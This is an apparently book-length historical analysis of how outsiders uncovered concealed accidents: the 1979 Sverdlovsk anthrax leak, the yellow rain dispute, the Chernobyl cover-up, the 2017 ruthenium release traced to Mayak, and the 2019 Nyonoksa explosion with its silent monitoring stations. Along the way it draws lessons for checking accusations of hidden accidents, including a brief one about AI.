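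To find the source, the team needed to know where the victims had been. A member of parliament gave them a list of 68 dead and their addresses, which the government had compiled from KGB records to compensate the families. The team checked the list against the graves, where 61 markers matched, and against the autopsy notes and surviving hospital lists. Guillemin's interviewers visited relatives and friends of 43 of the dead, along with nine survivors or their families, and asked where each patient had worked and spent the first week of April. The team excluded three people whose tissue did not support the diagnosis and added an unidentified man, which brought the totals to 66 deaths and 11 survivors.

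They knew where 66 of these 77 patients lived and worked, and placed each one where he or she had probably been in the daytime. Most workers were placed at their workplaces, and pensioners, night workers and people on holiday at home. This put 57 of the 66 in a narrow strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Three more lived in the strip but worked elsewhere, and placing them at home instead brought the total to 60. This adjustment favours the theory of a cloud, but the pattern is just as clear without it. Of the remaining six, three had jobs that might have taken them into the strip, such as driving a truck.

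The date came from five men who lived and worked outside the area. They had attended military reserve classes at Compound 32, an army base next to the laboratory, and had gone home each evening. The classes began on Monday 2 April, which one family's diary confirmed. If the men caught anthrax at the base, they caught it in the daytime that week.

The team then obtained weather records from the city's airport. The strip lay along a compass bearing of about 330 degrees. Between 2 April and the first recorded illness on 4 April, the wind blew along that line only on 2 April, when it came from between 320 and 350 degrees from four in the morning until seven in the evening. During the rest of the month, it came from that direction in fewer than 2 per cent of the weather reports.

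Livestock had died further south, in six villages all on the same line. In Abramovo, the furthest at 50 kilometres from the laboratory, the first two sheep died on 5 April, and owners confirmed the losses in interviews. For the meat explanation to be true, animals had to fall ill before people did. Soviet documents mentioned two animal deaths in the area before 5 April, but the team found no confirmed diagnosis of anthrax before that date.

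Contaminated meat could have infected workers at one factory or customers of one market. It does not easily explain why welders, pensioners and visiting reservists were infected along a line that matched one day's wind, or why contaminated bone meal would have killed sheep in villages further along the same line. The map also removes the need for the second wave of infection that the Americans had proposed. Incubation could last 43 days, the longest period the team found among the dead, so a single cloud was enough to explain the late cases.

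One objection was that a leak from Compound 19 should have made far more people ill close to the laboratory. Meselson and colleagues answered that a cloud widens as it thins. They calculated that between 300 metres and three kilometres downwind, the dose along the cloud's centre fell by a factor of 40, but the total dose across its width fell only by a factor of four.

They could not say what the laboratory had been doing or how much had escaped. Their estimate ran from a few milligrams to nearly a gram, depending on how much people differ in their resistance. If people differ as widely as the monkeys in one large experiment did, nine inhaled spores would be enough to kill 2 per cent of those exposed. If everyone is equally susceptible, the release must have been about 150 times larger. US intelligence analysts thought even the higher figure was far too low and argued for several pounds.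 The amount matters because a gram could have escaped from permitted defensive research, while several pounds would suggest a weapons factory.

Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the Soviet programme who moved to the United States, said that Compound 19 was producing anthrax on an industrial scale. He told PBS Frontline that workers had forgotten to replace a filter in an exhaust system. Meselson told Statecraft that he didn't know whether the filter story was true. In *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity* in the New York Times, Wade (1994) asked why Moscow would have gone to such lengths to hide a mere research accident. That is a fair point, although a secretive army might hide any accident that killed civilians.

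Geneticists later examined the bacteria in tissue from the victims. *Single Nucleotide Polymorphism Typing of Bacillus anthracis from Sverdlovsk Tissue* placed the main strain in a large family found across Europe and Asia. This fits reports that the army had used a strain called Anthrax 836, first isolated from a rodent in the city of Kirov in the 1950s. Strains from such a widespread family could also infect a cow naturally, so the match adds little to the evidence from the map. In *A Bacillus anthracis Genome Sequence from the Sverdlovsk 1979 Autopsy Specimens*, Sahl, Pearson and colleagues (2016) have since recovered a genome of the strain from the autopsy specimens.

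### Yellow rain

In September 1981, with the Sverdlovsk dispute unresolved, the Reagan administration made a second charge under the same treaty. It said Soviet-backed forces in South-East Asia were attacking people with trichothecenes, poisons that certain fungi produce. Refugees had described a yellow rain that made them ill, and a laboratory found the toxins in yellow-spotted leaves that American officials had collected. A CIA estimate of February 1982 attributed thousands of deaths to chemical attacks in the region.

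The spots were full of pollen. According to the Science History Institute's magazine Distillations, the grains were hollow because giant Asian honey bees had digested the protein inside them, and Meselson's team found about as much toxin on other plants in the region as on the spotted leaves. Meselson concluded that yellow rain was bee droppings. In 1984 a swarm passed over him and Tom Seeley, a bee expert at Yale. A press report, *Scientists call “yellow rain” claim a lot of old bee faeces*, described a five-minute shower of droppings that left about 200 spots per square metre.

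One result supported Meselson's critics. In the Wall Street Journal article *The 'Bee Feces' Theory Undone*, Kucewicz (1985) reported that Meselson had sent samples of food and droppings from Thailand to two laboratories and that neither had found any toxin. This undermined his original suggestion that the poison occurred naturally in the droppings, but it did not show that anyone had used it as a weapon.

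Bees can explain the spots, but chemical attacks could still have happened in Laos or Cambodia. The burden of proof was on the US government, however, and Seeley, Nowicke and colleagues pointed out that it had neither a medically confirmed victim nor a munition. *The Yellow Rain Affair*, a later review of the declassified files, found that the government had dismissed or withheld contrary evidence and had not sought independent review. Meselson and his collaborators wrote much of this criticism, so it is not wholly independent. Wade, who faulted Meselson over Sverdlovsk, thought he was right about the bees.

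The administration never withdrew the yellow rain charge. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson noted in *Yellow Rain* (1987) that the administration was still repeating it to Congress that year. This also damaged the credibility of the Sverdlovsk accusation, which was true. In 1988 the Federation of American Scientists dismissed both allegations, saying that the administration repeated them every year on "largely discredited" evidence.

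### Telling a true accusation from a false one

During the Cold War, Washington had reason to accuse Moscow whether or not the evidence was good. Suppose, for illustration, that a government would publish such a charge in 80 per cent of cases where its rival was guilty and 40 per cent of cases where its rival was innocent. Hearing the charge should then only double the odds of guilt. A denial is even weaker evidence, since a rival would deny the charge either way. Moscow's refusal to let investigators into Sverdlovsk was also weak evidence, because the city was closed to most foreigners anyway.

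Scientists who doubted the American accusation were right to want more than the government's word, but they mistakenly applied a looser standard to the Soviet account. They were impressed by its detail and consistency, even though a government that controls the doctors and the records can produce a consistent story whether or not it is true. The American account was right about the cause, although it contained many errors because it came from rumours and distant observation.

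Outsiders can better judge an accusation by looking for evidence that neither government selected and that would look different if the accusation were false. For yellow rain, this meant testing leaves from places where nobody had reported an attack. If the accusation were true, those leaves should have had lower toxin levels than leaves from the reported attack sites, but they didn't. For Sverdlovsk, it meant comparing where the victims had been with the wind direction. If the United States or China accused the other of hiding an AI accident, outsiders would need a similar test, such as looking for traces on computers that belong to neither government.

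Some of the evidence on Sverdlovsk was available almost from the start. The airport had routinely reported its wind readings to the international weather service. In 1980 a Soviet veterinary journal named villages where animals had died. Meselson looked them up, noticed that four lay in a straight line, and thought there might be a road along it.

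## Chernobyl and the reactor accidents hidden before it

The Kyshtym and Sverdlovsk accidents happened at military sites, but Chernobyl was a civilian power station. Its fourth reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, two months after the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, championed glasnost (openness) at a party congress. His government admitted the accident on the third day but hid an important part of the cause. The Soviet authorities had also kept quiet about earlier trouble with reactors of the same design, so the people running the fourth reactor did not know about its worst fault.

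### Three warnings

The best source on these warnings is the International Atomic Energy Agency's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), usually called INSAG-7. The agency's advisers wrote it to correct their own 1986 report. It reprints the 1991 findings of a Soviet commission led by Nikolai Shteynberg.

The first accident was on 30 November 1975 at the Leningrad plant, which had the earliest reactor of the Chernobyl type, known as the RBMK. It released radioactivity, and officials blamed a badly made fuel channel. But the ministry responsible for the design set up a commission, whose papers from May 1976 discuss weaknesses in the reactor itself. The Kurchatov Institute, the project's scientific adviser, wanted a faster emergency shutdown system, which engineers installed only after 1986. According to Shteynberg's commission, nobody told the managers of the other RBMK plants the real cause of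 the accident.

In September 1982, fuel failed in Chernobyl's first reactor. The KGB reported on the accident the next day, in a document the Wilson Center has since published, and the authorities classified the information. Rappler's *Unsealed Soviet archives reveal cover-ups at Chernobyl plant before disaster* (2021) quotes a KGB report on the radiation release that mentions measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors".

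The third warning concerned the control rods. The upper part of each rod absorbed neutrons and slowed the chain reaction, and a length of graphite hung below it. When an operator withdrew a rod completely, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with 1.25 metres of water beneath it. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite. As the rod came back down, the graphite pushed this water out, so the reaction at the bottom of the core briefly sped up. Later research found that with the equivalent of only seven rods in the core, an emergency shutdown would increase the reaction for the first eight seconds.

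Engineers discovered the effect in late 1983 while starting up two new reactors, one at Ignalina in Lithuania and the other the Chernobyl reactor that later exploded. The Kurchatov Institute warned that the effect was extremely dangerous. In 1984 the chief design organisation told every RBMK plant that it intended to limit how many rods operators could fully withdraw. It never imposed the limit, and according to Shteynberg's commission nobody explained the danger to the operators. Chernobyl's managers may have received a notice about the rods, but the people in the control room did not know that the shutdown button could make things worse. They knew of a rule setting a minimum number of rods to keep in the core, but thought it was meant to keep the power evenly spread.

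The designers probably didn't expect a disaster. Many people in the industry believed the dangerous conditions would never arise, and nobody had calculated what would happen if they did. The designers neglected the rod problem more than they concealed it. The Leningrad accident is closer to concealment, because some officials had a better explanation than the one they gave the plants. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the same ministry that had designed the reactor, so no independent body could press for repairs.

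The KGB also sent warnings. The Wilson Center's *Chernobyl* records that in February 1979 its chairman, Yuri Andropov, reported construction flaws that "might lead to failures and accidents". In August 1984 a KGB officer in Kyiv summarised specialists' concerns that the reactors were unreliable and lacked protective layers, in a report included in the Wilson Center's *28 Newly Translated Documents on Chernobyl, 1973-1991*. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine declassifies 190 more KGB documents on Chornobyl disaster*, officials in Kyiv tried and failed to interest Moscow in the plant's problems. Some warnings therefore reached higher officials, but because the warnings were secret, those officials faced no public pressure to act on them.

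### From the control room to Tass

Shortly after midnight on 26 April, the reactor's power fell almost to zero while the crew was preparing an electrical test. They withdrew more rods to raise it again, and started the test at 01:23:04 with the equivalent of eight rods in the core, though the rules required at least 15. Thirty-six seconds later the engineer at the controls pressed the emergency shutdown button, and within seconds the power surged and the reactor blew apart. Shteynberg's commission could not establish why the engineer pressed the button, since it found nothing in the readings that required a shutdown. INSAG-7 is more cautious than the commission about what started the surge, but considers the rods "probably" decisive.

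The plant's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, told Vladimir Dolgikh, the party secretary in Moscow in charge of heavy industry, that the fire was out and the reactor undamaged. Vitaly Vorotnikov, a member of the party's ruling committee, the Politburo, recorded the report in his diary, which is included in the National Security Archive's *Top Secret Chernobyl* (2019).

The energy ministry then put a similar version in writing. In an urgent report, *About the accident At Energy Block No 4 of Chernobyl NPS*, deputy minister Makukhin (1986) mentioned an explosion "in the upper part of the reactor compartment" and damage to roofs and walls. He wrote that firefighters had put out the fire by 03:30 and that staff were cooling the core, although no intact core remained. He also wrote that health officials saw no need to evacuate the nearby city of Pripyat.

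Some time after ten that morning, Bryukhanov signed a report for his party superiors in Kyiv and Moscow that greatly understated the radiation. The scale of the catastrophe was already becoming obvious, according to *An Explosion Occurred in Power Unit No. 4*, the journalist Adam Higginbotham's guide to the Soviet documents.

The KGB's reports were no better. Geist's *Political Fallout* (2014) explains that the plant's working radiation meters could measure no more than 1,000 microroentgens an hour. The KGB reported that radiation at the accident site was "up to" 1,000 microroentgens an hour, but the true level was about 10,000 times higher. A meter at the top of its scale shows that the radiation is at least that strong, so somebody at the plant or in the KGB had reported a minimum as a maximum.

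Pravda journalist Vladimir Gubarev later told the party leadership that the radiation situation in Pripyat had been clear within an hour, but that the local authorities were paralysed without orders from Moscow. Civil defence officers urged the government to warn people and move them out.

A government commission under the deputy prime minister Boris Shcherbina flew to the site, and at eight that evening the Ukrainian government secretly ordered preparations for an evacuation with 1,125 buses. The buses left the following afternoon, about 36 hours after the explosion.

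The Politburo discussed the accident on Monday, 28 April. Its working record, the National Security Archive's *Extraordinary Session of the CC CPSU Politburo* (1986), shows that its information had improved since Saturday. Dolgikh reported 1,000 roentgens near the reactor, about a million times the KGB's Saturday figure, and said that the reactor was lost and 130 people had radiation poisoning. The prime minister, Nikolai Ryzhkov, said that Saturday's information had been "more or less calm" but the situation had proved more complicated once officials reached the site. Dolgikh was still wrong about some things, including his claim that the staff had followed the regulations.

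Gorbachev wanted a quick announcement, and nobody at the meeting argued for silence. Anatoly Dobrynin, a former ambassador to Washington, said the Americans would notice the radioactive cloud anyway. Andrei Gromyko, the head of state and a former foreign minister, wanted wording that would not cause panic. Later that day, after Swedish monitors had detected the fallout, Tass announced the accident. According to a timeline from Cal State LA, Soviet officials falsely said the situation was under control.

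### What each level had to lose

The documents rarely record anyone's motives, but it is fairly clear that Bryukhanov had reason to fear reporting the accident accurately. He was responsible for the plant, and the authorities had opened a criminal investigation by Monday. In 1987 a court convicted him and several of his staff. He may also have found it hard to believe that the reactor was gone, and we can't tell from the documents how much of his report came from denial and how much from fear.

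The energy ministry ran the plants and had to keep electricity flowing. A 1983 report on Ukraine's nuclear plants, which Geist cites, measured the effects of safety problems only in lost production. The ministry behind the report asked to take over running the plants, but wanted another organisation to remain responsible for safety.

Officials in Kyiv risked overstepping their authority if they ordered a city evacuated themselves, and risked angering Moscow if the emergency turned out to be small. The KGB was supposed to keep order, while the civil defence organisation was supposed to protect people in a disaster. Geist argues that the party and the KGB, unlike civil defence, worried more about their legitimacy than about public health.

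The reactor's designers had the most to lose from an honest account of the cause, because every other RBMK plant had the same fault. On 1 May V. P. Volkov, who led a research group on RBMK safety at the Kurchatov Institute, told the institute's director, Anatoly Aleksandrov, that the design, not the operators, had caused the accident. On 9 May he wrote to the country's leaders. In June, Aleksandrov, whose institute had advised on the reactor, chaired two meetings at which a council on nuclear power examined the accident. The council paid little attention to calculations supporting Volkov's view and blamed the staff alone.

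### When the leaders knew

For most of Saturday, the leaders in Moscow were badly misinformed. They can be blamed for building a system that punished people for reporting bad news, but the surviving papers don't show that they knew the reactor was destroyed and hid it that day. By Sunday they knew enough to evacuate a city, but they told the public nothing until Monday. Confusion may explain some of the delay, since they were still getting new and conflicting figures.

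The concealment after the announcement was deliberate. On 8 May, party propagandists received a circular, to be destroyed after reading, which stated that the authorities were keeping the population "promptly and fully informed". On 21 May, a deputy health minister ordered Ukrainian doctors to record a nervous disorder, with no mention of radiation, for patients who had been exposed to radiation but had no acute radiation sickness.

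The leaders soon learned the cause as well. The second volume of *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) includes the record of a Politburo meeting on 3 July 1986. Shcherbina blamed the staff for serious violations but also said that RBMK reactors were "potentially dangerous". He told the meeting that RBMK plants had had 381 emergency shutdowns in five years, and he named the ministry and institutes responsible for the design. According to Higginbotham, a list of 26 secret topics was circulated the next day, and the first was information revealing "the true reasons for the accident".

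In August, Soviet scientists told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the primary cause was an extremely improbable combination of violations by the staff. They admitted that the reactor could become unstable at low power but did not mention the fault in the rods. They also falsely said that the rules forbade running the reactor for long at such low power. The IAEA's advisers found the account plausible. Nuclear Engineering International recounts that Western nuclear experts endorsed the emphasis on human error because they were trying to reassure the public that such an accident could not happen in their own countries.

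Foreign analysts still found the missing part of the cause. The Soviet delegation had supplied data on the reactor's condition just before the explosion, and some analysts could not reproduce the power surge from the causes it had admitted, so they proposed that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the effect at a conference in Vienna in the autumn of 1987, though their main paper there still supported the official account. Like the missing caesium at Kyshtym, the published figures were a clue to something the Soviet authorities had left out.

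The secrecy also made true statements hard to believe. Rumours in Ukraine put the dead at up to 600, and a Western news agency reported that the toll might exceed 2,000. A US intelligence memo called the official figure of two "preposterous", but two people had died on the first day.

### Did the Soviet collapse bring the accidents to light?

People often credit the end of the Soviet Union with exposing its accidents. The cases so far support only part of this claim.

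| Accident | What outsiders had already shown | What glasnost added | What came out after the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyshtym, 1957 | An exile's account, CIA files released on request, and the likely source from ecology papers | Official admission in 1989 | Detailed studies drawing on Soviet records |
| Sverdlovsk, 1979 | Émigré reports and an American accusation with many errors | Soviet journalists' interviews with doctors | Yeltsin's admission and the study that located the source |
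| Chernobyl, 1986: the explosion | Fallout over Sweden | An official account of events, partly false | Papers showing what officials told one another |
| Chernobyl, 1986: the rods | Foreign calculations | An admission in 1987 and a critical Soviet report in 1991 | Proof that the leaders knew of design faults in July 1986 |

Before the Soviet Union fell, outsiders knew that something had happened in all of these cases and had worked out much of the cause of the Kyshtym and Chernobyl disasters. They had not done the same for Sverdlovsk, because Meselson's team could map the victims only after the collapse.

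The archives mainly added evidence about who knew. Foreign physicists could show that the Vienna account was incomplete, but they could not show that the Politburo had heard about the design faults the month before.

Official files also matter for accidents too small to alarm other countries. The IAEA's advisers based their account of what had happened at Leningrad on the work of Shteynberg's commission, which the Soviet state set up in its last years, before it collapsed. The KGB's file on the 1982 accident became public in Ukraine after independence. Other accidents may have left no trace abroad and their files may still be closed, so the known cases probably make outside detection look more reliable than it was.

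The fall of the Soviet regime did not automatically make its files public. In December 1991 Alla Yaroshinskaya, a journalist and member of the Soviet parliament, saw workers loading the parliament's archives into cars. They included the secret records of the Politburo's Chernobyl group. Officials refused to let her copy the records, so she used a photocopier at the newspaper Izvestia. She published them in 1992. That same year, the dissident Vladimir Bukovsky secretly copied other party files, which are now in the Bukovsky Archive.

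Russia and Ukraine have treated Soviet secrets differently. Almost all the working records of Politburo meetings were still secret in Russia in 2019, according to the National Security Archive. Ukraine has published hundreds of KGB papers on Chernobyl, including 229 in one volume that the Security Service of Ukraine helped to present. Ukraine has a political interest in exposing Moscow's failures, which may affect which documents it publishes. However, the IAEA's report is independent evidence of the 1982 accident and the design faults.

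Secrecy continued under glasnost. In September 1987 Shcherbina approved a decree that kept secret almost all data on the environmental damage, including which areas had radiation above the permitted level. In November 1988 the physicist Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that officials were obstructing a nuclear engineer's book about Chernobyl, and that foreigners knew more about the disaster than Soviet citizens did.

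Chernobyl also helped bring about the political change that later exposed its secrets. By 1989 the secrecy had fed public distrust and unrest in the contaminated regions. The Moscow Times' *Chernobyl* (2019) reviews a book by the historian Serhii Plokhy, who calls the disaster the beginning of the end of the Soviet Union. Twenty years after the accident, Gorbachev wrote that it had done "more than anything else" to make freer expression possible.

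## Radiation detected from abroad: Sweden 1986, ruthenium 2017, Nyonoksa 2019

Sweden detected the cloud from Chernobyl on the same day that Anatoly Dobrynin told the Politburo that the Americans would notice it. Airborne radioactivity gives outsiders unusually good evidence of an accident, because it crosses borders and its composition depends on where it came from.

### How stations trace a release

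A monitoring station pumps air through a filter for a few hours to a week. Technicians then measure the gamma rays from the filter. Each radioactive isotope emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the technicians can identify which isotopes the filter has caught and how much of each. According to Physics Today's *Widespread radioactive plume in 2017 likely came from Russia* (2019), a laboratory in Milan can detect a tenth of a microbecquerel in a cubic metre of air, which is about one radioactive decay every four months.

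As the Oak Ridge researchers showed with the Kyshtym fallout, the mixture of isotopes can reveal the kind of source and the age of the material. Ruthenium-103 has a half-life of 39 days and ruthenium-106 one of 372 days, so once fuel leaves a reactor, the ratio of ruthenium-103 to ruthenium-106 halves about every 44 days. It falls by a factor of about 100,000 after two years and about ten billion after four. Measurable ruthenium-103 in the air therefore means that the fuel was in a reactor fairly recently.

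To locate the source of a release, meteorologists use recorded winds to trace the air back hour by hour from the station and time of the sample. A single back-trajectory usually passes over many possible sites. With readings from many stations, they can also simulate a release from each candidate site and see which one best reproduces the measurements, including those from stations that found nothing. They use the same simulations to estimate the amount and date of the release.

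### Forsmark, 28 April 1986

Rain fell on parts of Sweden on Sunday 27 April. According to the Kyiv Post, an employee's shoes set off the radiation detectors at the Forsmark nuclear plant, north of Stockholm, at 7:30 the next morning. Managers feared the plant was leaking and sent about 800 people to an assembly point ten kilometres away. Staff found nothing abnormal inside the reactor buildings or coming from the chimneys, but the ground outside was contaminated.

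The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection described the next few hours in *Chernobyl – its impact on Sweden* (1986). The institute heard from Forsmark at about ten o'clock. Soon afterwards, a research centre 200 kilometres down the coast and the Finnish and Danish authorities also reported abnormal radiation, which made a leak at Forsmark an unlikely explanation.

At 12:15 the news reached Sweden's defence research institute, which ran a network of very sensitive air samplers to detect nuclear weapons tests. Its staff analysed the latest filter from Stockholm, and the ratios between the isotopes showed that there had been a reactor accident somewhere. The back-trajectories that the weather service sent the institute each morning showed that day's air arriving from the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine. This ruled out every Swedish reactor and left five Soviet sites, including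 Chernobyl. The institute reported its conclusions at around one o'clock.

Sweden could have known about the radiation sooner. It had 25 permanent radiation meters dating from the bomb tests of around 1960, and some began to show a rise on Sunday. The radiation institute started collecting their readings systematically only on Monday morning, after the alarm at Forsmark.

Swedish diplomats in Moscow asked Soviet officials that afternoon whether there had been an accident, and the officials said they knew of none. Tass announced the accident that evening. Christensen (1986), in *Soviets say reactor damaged in Ukraine nuclear accident*, called the statement unprecedented. The statement named the plant, which the Swedes had not been able to identify, and acknowledged that people had been hurt.

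Energia.gr's *How Sweden alerted the world about the danger of the Chernobyl disaster* credits Forsmark with a crucial role in forcing the Soviet government to open up about the accident. This is plausible, but Gorbachev already wanted a quick announcement, and the prospect of detection may have mattered as much as the Swedish questions. The pressure produced only a partial admission. Swedish filters could not show why the reactor had exploded, and the Soviet government kept hiding the fault in the control rods.

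### The duty to notify

Governments meeting in Vienna adopted the IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) five months after the Chernobyl explosion. It applies when an accident releases radioactive material that has crossed or may cross a border, in amounts that could matter for another country's safety. The state responsible must then "forthwith" tell the IAEA and the countries at risk what happened, when and where. It must also promptly supply details such as the known or assumed cause and the composition of the release.

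The convention covers a list of facilities and activities that includes reactors, fuel plants, waste stores and some uses of radioactive isotopes, but not nuclear weapons. States "may notify" one another of accidents outside the list, so reporting a weapons accident is voluntary.

Even for a listed facility, the state that had the accident first judges whether it could matter abroad. The convention gives the IAEA no power to inspect the site. The state can supply the details in confidence, and the convention does not require anyone to inform the public. The convention would probably not have required the Soviet Union to report the Kyshtym explosion. A waste tank is on the list, but the mapped fallout lay deep inside the country.

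### The ruthenium cloud of 2017

On 2 October 2017 the Milan laboratory reported ruthenium-106 in the air, and within days 27 other European countries had found it too. The highest concentrations, about 150 millibecquerels per cubic metre, were harmless, but no one had measured so much of this isotope in Europe since Chernobyl. The IAEA asked 43 countries in the region for an explanation, and none reported an accident.

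In November the French nuclear safety institute IRSN traced the cloud to somewhere between the Volga and the Urals. IRSN's *Detection in October 2017 of Ruthenium 106 in France and in Europe* (2018) named Mayak, the plant whose waste tank exploded in 1957, as one possible source, but said the site remained uncertain. The largest study, Masson and colleagues' *Airborne concentrations and chemical considerations of radioactive ruthenium* (2019), drew on about 1,100 air measurements and 200 measurements of fallout in rain, soil and grass. Masson and colleagues estimated the release at about 250 terabecquerels and concluded that the ruthenium came from a plant in the southern Urals that reprocesses used nuclear fuel, possibly Mayak.

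They reached this conclusion largely by elimination. The cloud contained almost nothing but ruthenium, so it did not come from a damaged reactor, which would have released dozens of isotopes. The amount was also far too large for an accident with the ruthenium-106 that doctors use to treat eye tumours. The Mayak Production Association itself puts a typical ruthenium source at one to ten curies, and 250 terabecquerels is about 6,800 curies. Russian officials suggested that a satellite had burned up, but Physics World's *Experts point to Russia as source of radioactive ruthenium leak* reports that no satellite had gone missing and that ruthenium-106 decays too quickly to power one.

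Mayak also pointed out that some of the highest readings came from Romania, about 3,000 kilometres away. This was mostly because many Romanian stations take several readings a day, while most others in Europe take one a week. If a cloud takes 12 hours to pass, a filter that runs only for those hours shows its full concentration, while one that runs all week also samples six and a half days of clean air and shows a fourteenth as much. The frequent Romanian readings also showed the cloud moving west across the country, so it had come from somewhere further east.

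The release was probably connected to a physics experiment. Mayak had agreed to make an intense source of cerium-144 for SOX, a search for a new kind of neutrino at an Italian laboratory, after a French facility turned the job down. Half of any cerium-144 decays in 285 days, so a strong, compact source had to be made from recently used fuel. Georg Steinhauser, one of Masson's co-authors, told Physics Today that most reprocessing plants wait at least four years before handling used fuel. The traces of ruthenium-103 in the cloud suggested that this fuel was no more than about two years old. In December 2017 the leaders of SOX emailed their collaborators that "unexpected problems occurred" while Mayak was purifying the cerium, and two months later the French and Italian partners cancelled the experiment.

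Mayak also has a military history, so the ruthenium could have come from fuel used to make plutonium for weapons. Such fuel spends only a short time in a reactor and would look younger by this test than it really was. Hopp, Zok and colleagues (2020), in *Non-natural ruthenium isotope ratios of the undeclared 2017 atmospheric release*, checked this by measuring the stable isotopes in a few nanograms of ruthenium from an air filter in Vienna. The proportions of these isotopes depend on how a reactor used the fuel, not on how long ago. They matched fully used fuel from a Russian type of civilian power reactor, a fuel that Mayak routinely reprocesses.

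Rosatom, the state corporation that owns Mayak, denied any incident at its sites and said that only one station in Russia, in St Petersburg, had found ruthenium. Then, in November, Russia's own weather service published readings from two places near Mayak that were 986 and 440 times the previous month's level. The environment ministry called this an "incompetent evaluation", according to The Moscow Times' *Radiation Levels Well Below Limits, Russian Agencies Say* (2017). TASS's *Russian watchdog finds no excess radiation levels at nuclear facility in Urals* (2017) reported that the nuclear regulator had inspected Mayak and found no violations, but the inspection began about a month after the release. In December an adviser to Mayak's director conceded that reprocessing routinely produces ruthenium-106, but said the plant's emissions were so small that "we can only see it in the chimney",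 as quoted by Bellona (2017), an environmental group that campaigns against the Russian nuclear industry.

The Russian Academy of Sciences set up an international commission, which met twice in 2018. Its Russian chairman, Leonid Bolshov, accepted the European data but not the conclusion that the ruthenium came from Mayak, because the soil around the plant showed little contamination. This is the best Russian argument, and there is little evidence against it. A French group took eight soil samples near the plant and found significant ruthenium in one, which came from the cloud's likely path. According to a French member, all the foreign members placed the source in the Mayak region, the Russians disagreed, and the commission issued no final report.

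Hopp and colleagues wrote that no country had accepted responsibility as of 2020. Nobody seriously disputes that a large release happened, and the case for Mayak is strong, but it rests on inference. Russia had less reason to admit an accident than the Soviet Union had in 1986, since there was no city to evacuate and no burning reactor for satellites to photograph. The French commission member thought the release would rank at level 4 or 5 on the IAEA's seven-level scale, on which the 1979 Three Mile Island accident is a 5. But the agency doesn't rate an event until the country where it happened reports it, so Russia's silence left the release unrated.

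### The explosion at Nyonoksa in 2019

On 8 August 2019 an explosion at a naval missile range near Nyonoksa, on Russia's White Sea coast, killed five Rosatom employees. The defence ministry said radiation levels were normal. The weather service later said they had briefly risen to as much as 16 times normal in Severodvinsk, a city 25 kilometres away. Rosatom said the accident involved "isotopic power sources", a phrase that suggests a radioactive battery rather than a reactor.

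Analysts at the Middlebury Institute in California used satellite images and ship-tracking data to place one of Rosatom's nuclear cargo ships in the area. *Russian Weapons Accident Raises Nuclear Concerns* (Webb, 2019) reports that they concluded Russia had been testing a cruise missile powered by a small reactor. Later that month the weather service named four isotopes it had detected in Severodvinsk. *The Odds of Simultaneous Multiple Independent Detector Failures* (Pollack, 2019) explains that these isotopes confirmed nuclear fission. One of them, barium-139, has a half-life of less than an hour and a half, so the fission must have happened that day, which rules out an ordinary radioactive battery.

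In October the American diplomat Thomas DiNanno told the United Nations that a nuclear reaction had occurred while Russia was recovering one of these missiles from the seabed, where it had been since a failed test. DiNanno's *General Debate Statement* (2019) offered no evidence. The isotopes reported by the weather service support his claim that there was a nuclear reaction, but not his claim that the missile was being recovered from the seabed, and the Kremlin's spokesman had reportedly said that it was being tested at the time. As in 2017, a Russian agency had published some of the best evidence against the official account.

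When the IAEA asked about the Nyonoksa explosion, Russia replied that the notification convention did not apply because the facility was not for the peaceful use of nuclear energy. But the convention covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", with no exception for military ones. It restricts coverage to civilian purposes only for some uses of radioactive isotopes, so calling the device an isotopic power source also helped Russia's legal case. Russia could more reasonably have argued that no significant amount of radiation had crossed a border.

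### The stations that went silent

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. Its organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, collects data from more than 300 monitoring stations. Most monitor the ground, sea or air for vibrations or sound from explosions, and 80 are designed to sample the air for radioactive material. One seismic station and three that detect very low-frequency sound registered the blast at Nyonoksa.

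Russia hosts seven of the air-sampling stations and runs them itself. Those at Dubna and Kirov stopped sending data on 10 August, and by 13 August only two of the seven were still transmitting. The Russian operators blamed "communication and network issues".

Pollack reports a calculation by his colleague Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, who found it extraordinarily unlikely that five stations would fail independently within days of each other. A single fault could still have affected them all, but the stations went silent on different days, and the timing is suspicious. The University of Vienna's *The nuclear accident of 8 August 2019 in Nyonoksa near Severodvinsk (Russia)* describes a simulation of the cloud's path that the CTBTO published. In the simulation, the cloud reached Dubna on 10 August and Zalesovo, in Siberia, on 13 August, the days those stations stopped. The station at Bilibino, in the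 far north-east, also stopped on 13 August, although the cloud would have arrived there days later, if at all. A deliberate shutdown seems the likelier explanation, but nobody has proved it. By 20 August some stations were working again, and the CTBTO's head said they were sending the missing data.

By withholding its stations' data, Russia could hide what kind of device had exploded, though not the explosion itself. The arms-control expert Jeffrey Lewis said in Dawn's *Global network's nuclear sensors went offline after mystery blast* (2019) that the network was too dense for one country to hide an event this way. But in the simulation, by 18 August the cloud had reached only one station outside Russia, in Mongolia, and by then the shortest-lived isotopes would have decayed.

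Russia's deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was entirely voluntary. A CTBTO spokesperson agreed that it was "not binding", as Finnegan (2019) reported in *Russia says it doesn't have to share data on nuclear blast*, partly because the treaty was not yet in force. It was still not in force in September 2026, according to Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026), although 179 countries had ratified it. The treaty can take effect only after every country on a list of those with nuclear technology ratifies it, and the United States and China are among those that have not done so.

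When the stations transmit, the CTBTO passes their data to the governments that have signed the treaty, 184 of them in 2019, but not to the public. The CTBTO told journalists that the Russian stations had gone silent, and Russia objected. The ruthenium cloud was easier for outsiders to study because national laboratories across Europe shared their measurements and scientists published them. If the treaty's stations alone had detected it, the public would have had to rely on a government to disclose it, and the CIA's silence about Kyshtym suggests that governments don't always do so.

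## China's outbreak reporting from SARS in 2003 to Wuhan in 2020

Infected travellers can reveal a hidden outbreak, much as fallout reveals a reactor accident. In January 2020, scientists in London used three infected travellers from Wuhan to work out that the city had far more patients than officials had reported. After officials hid the spread of SARS in 2003, China had spent years on a reporting system meant to prevent hidden outbreaks.

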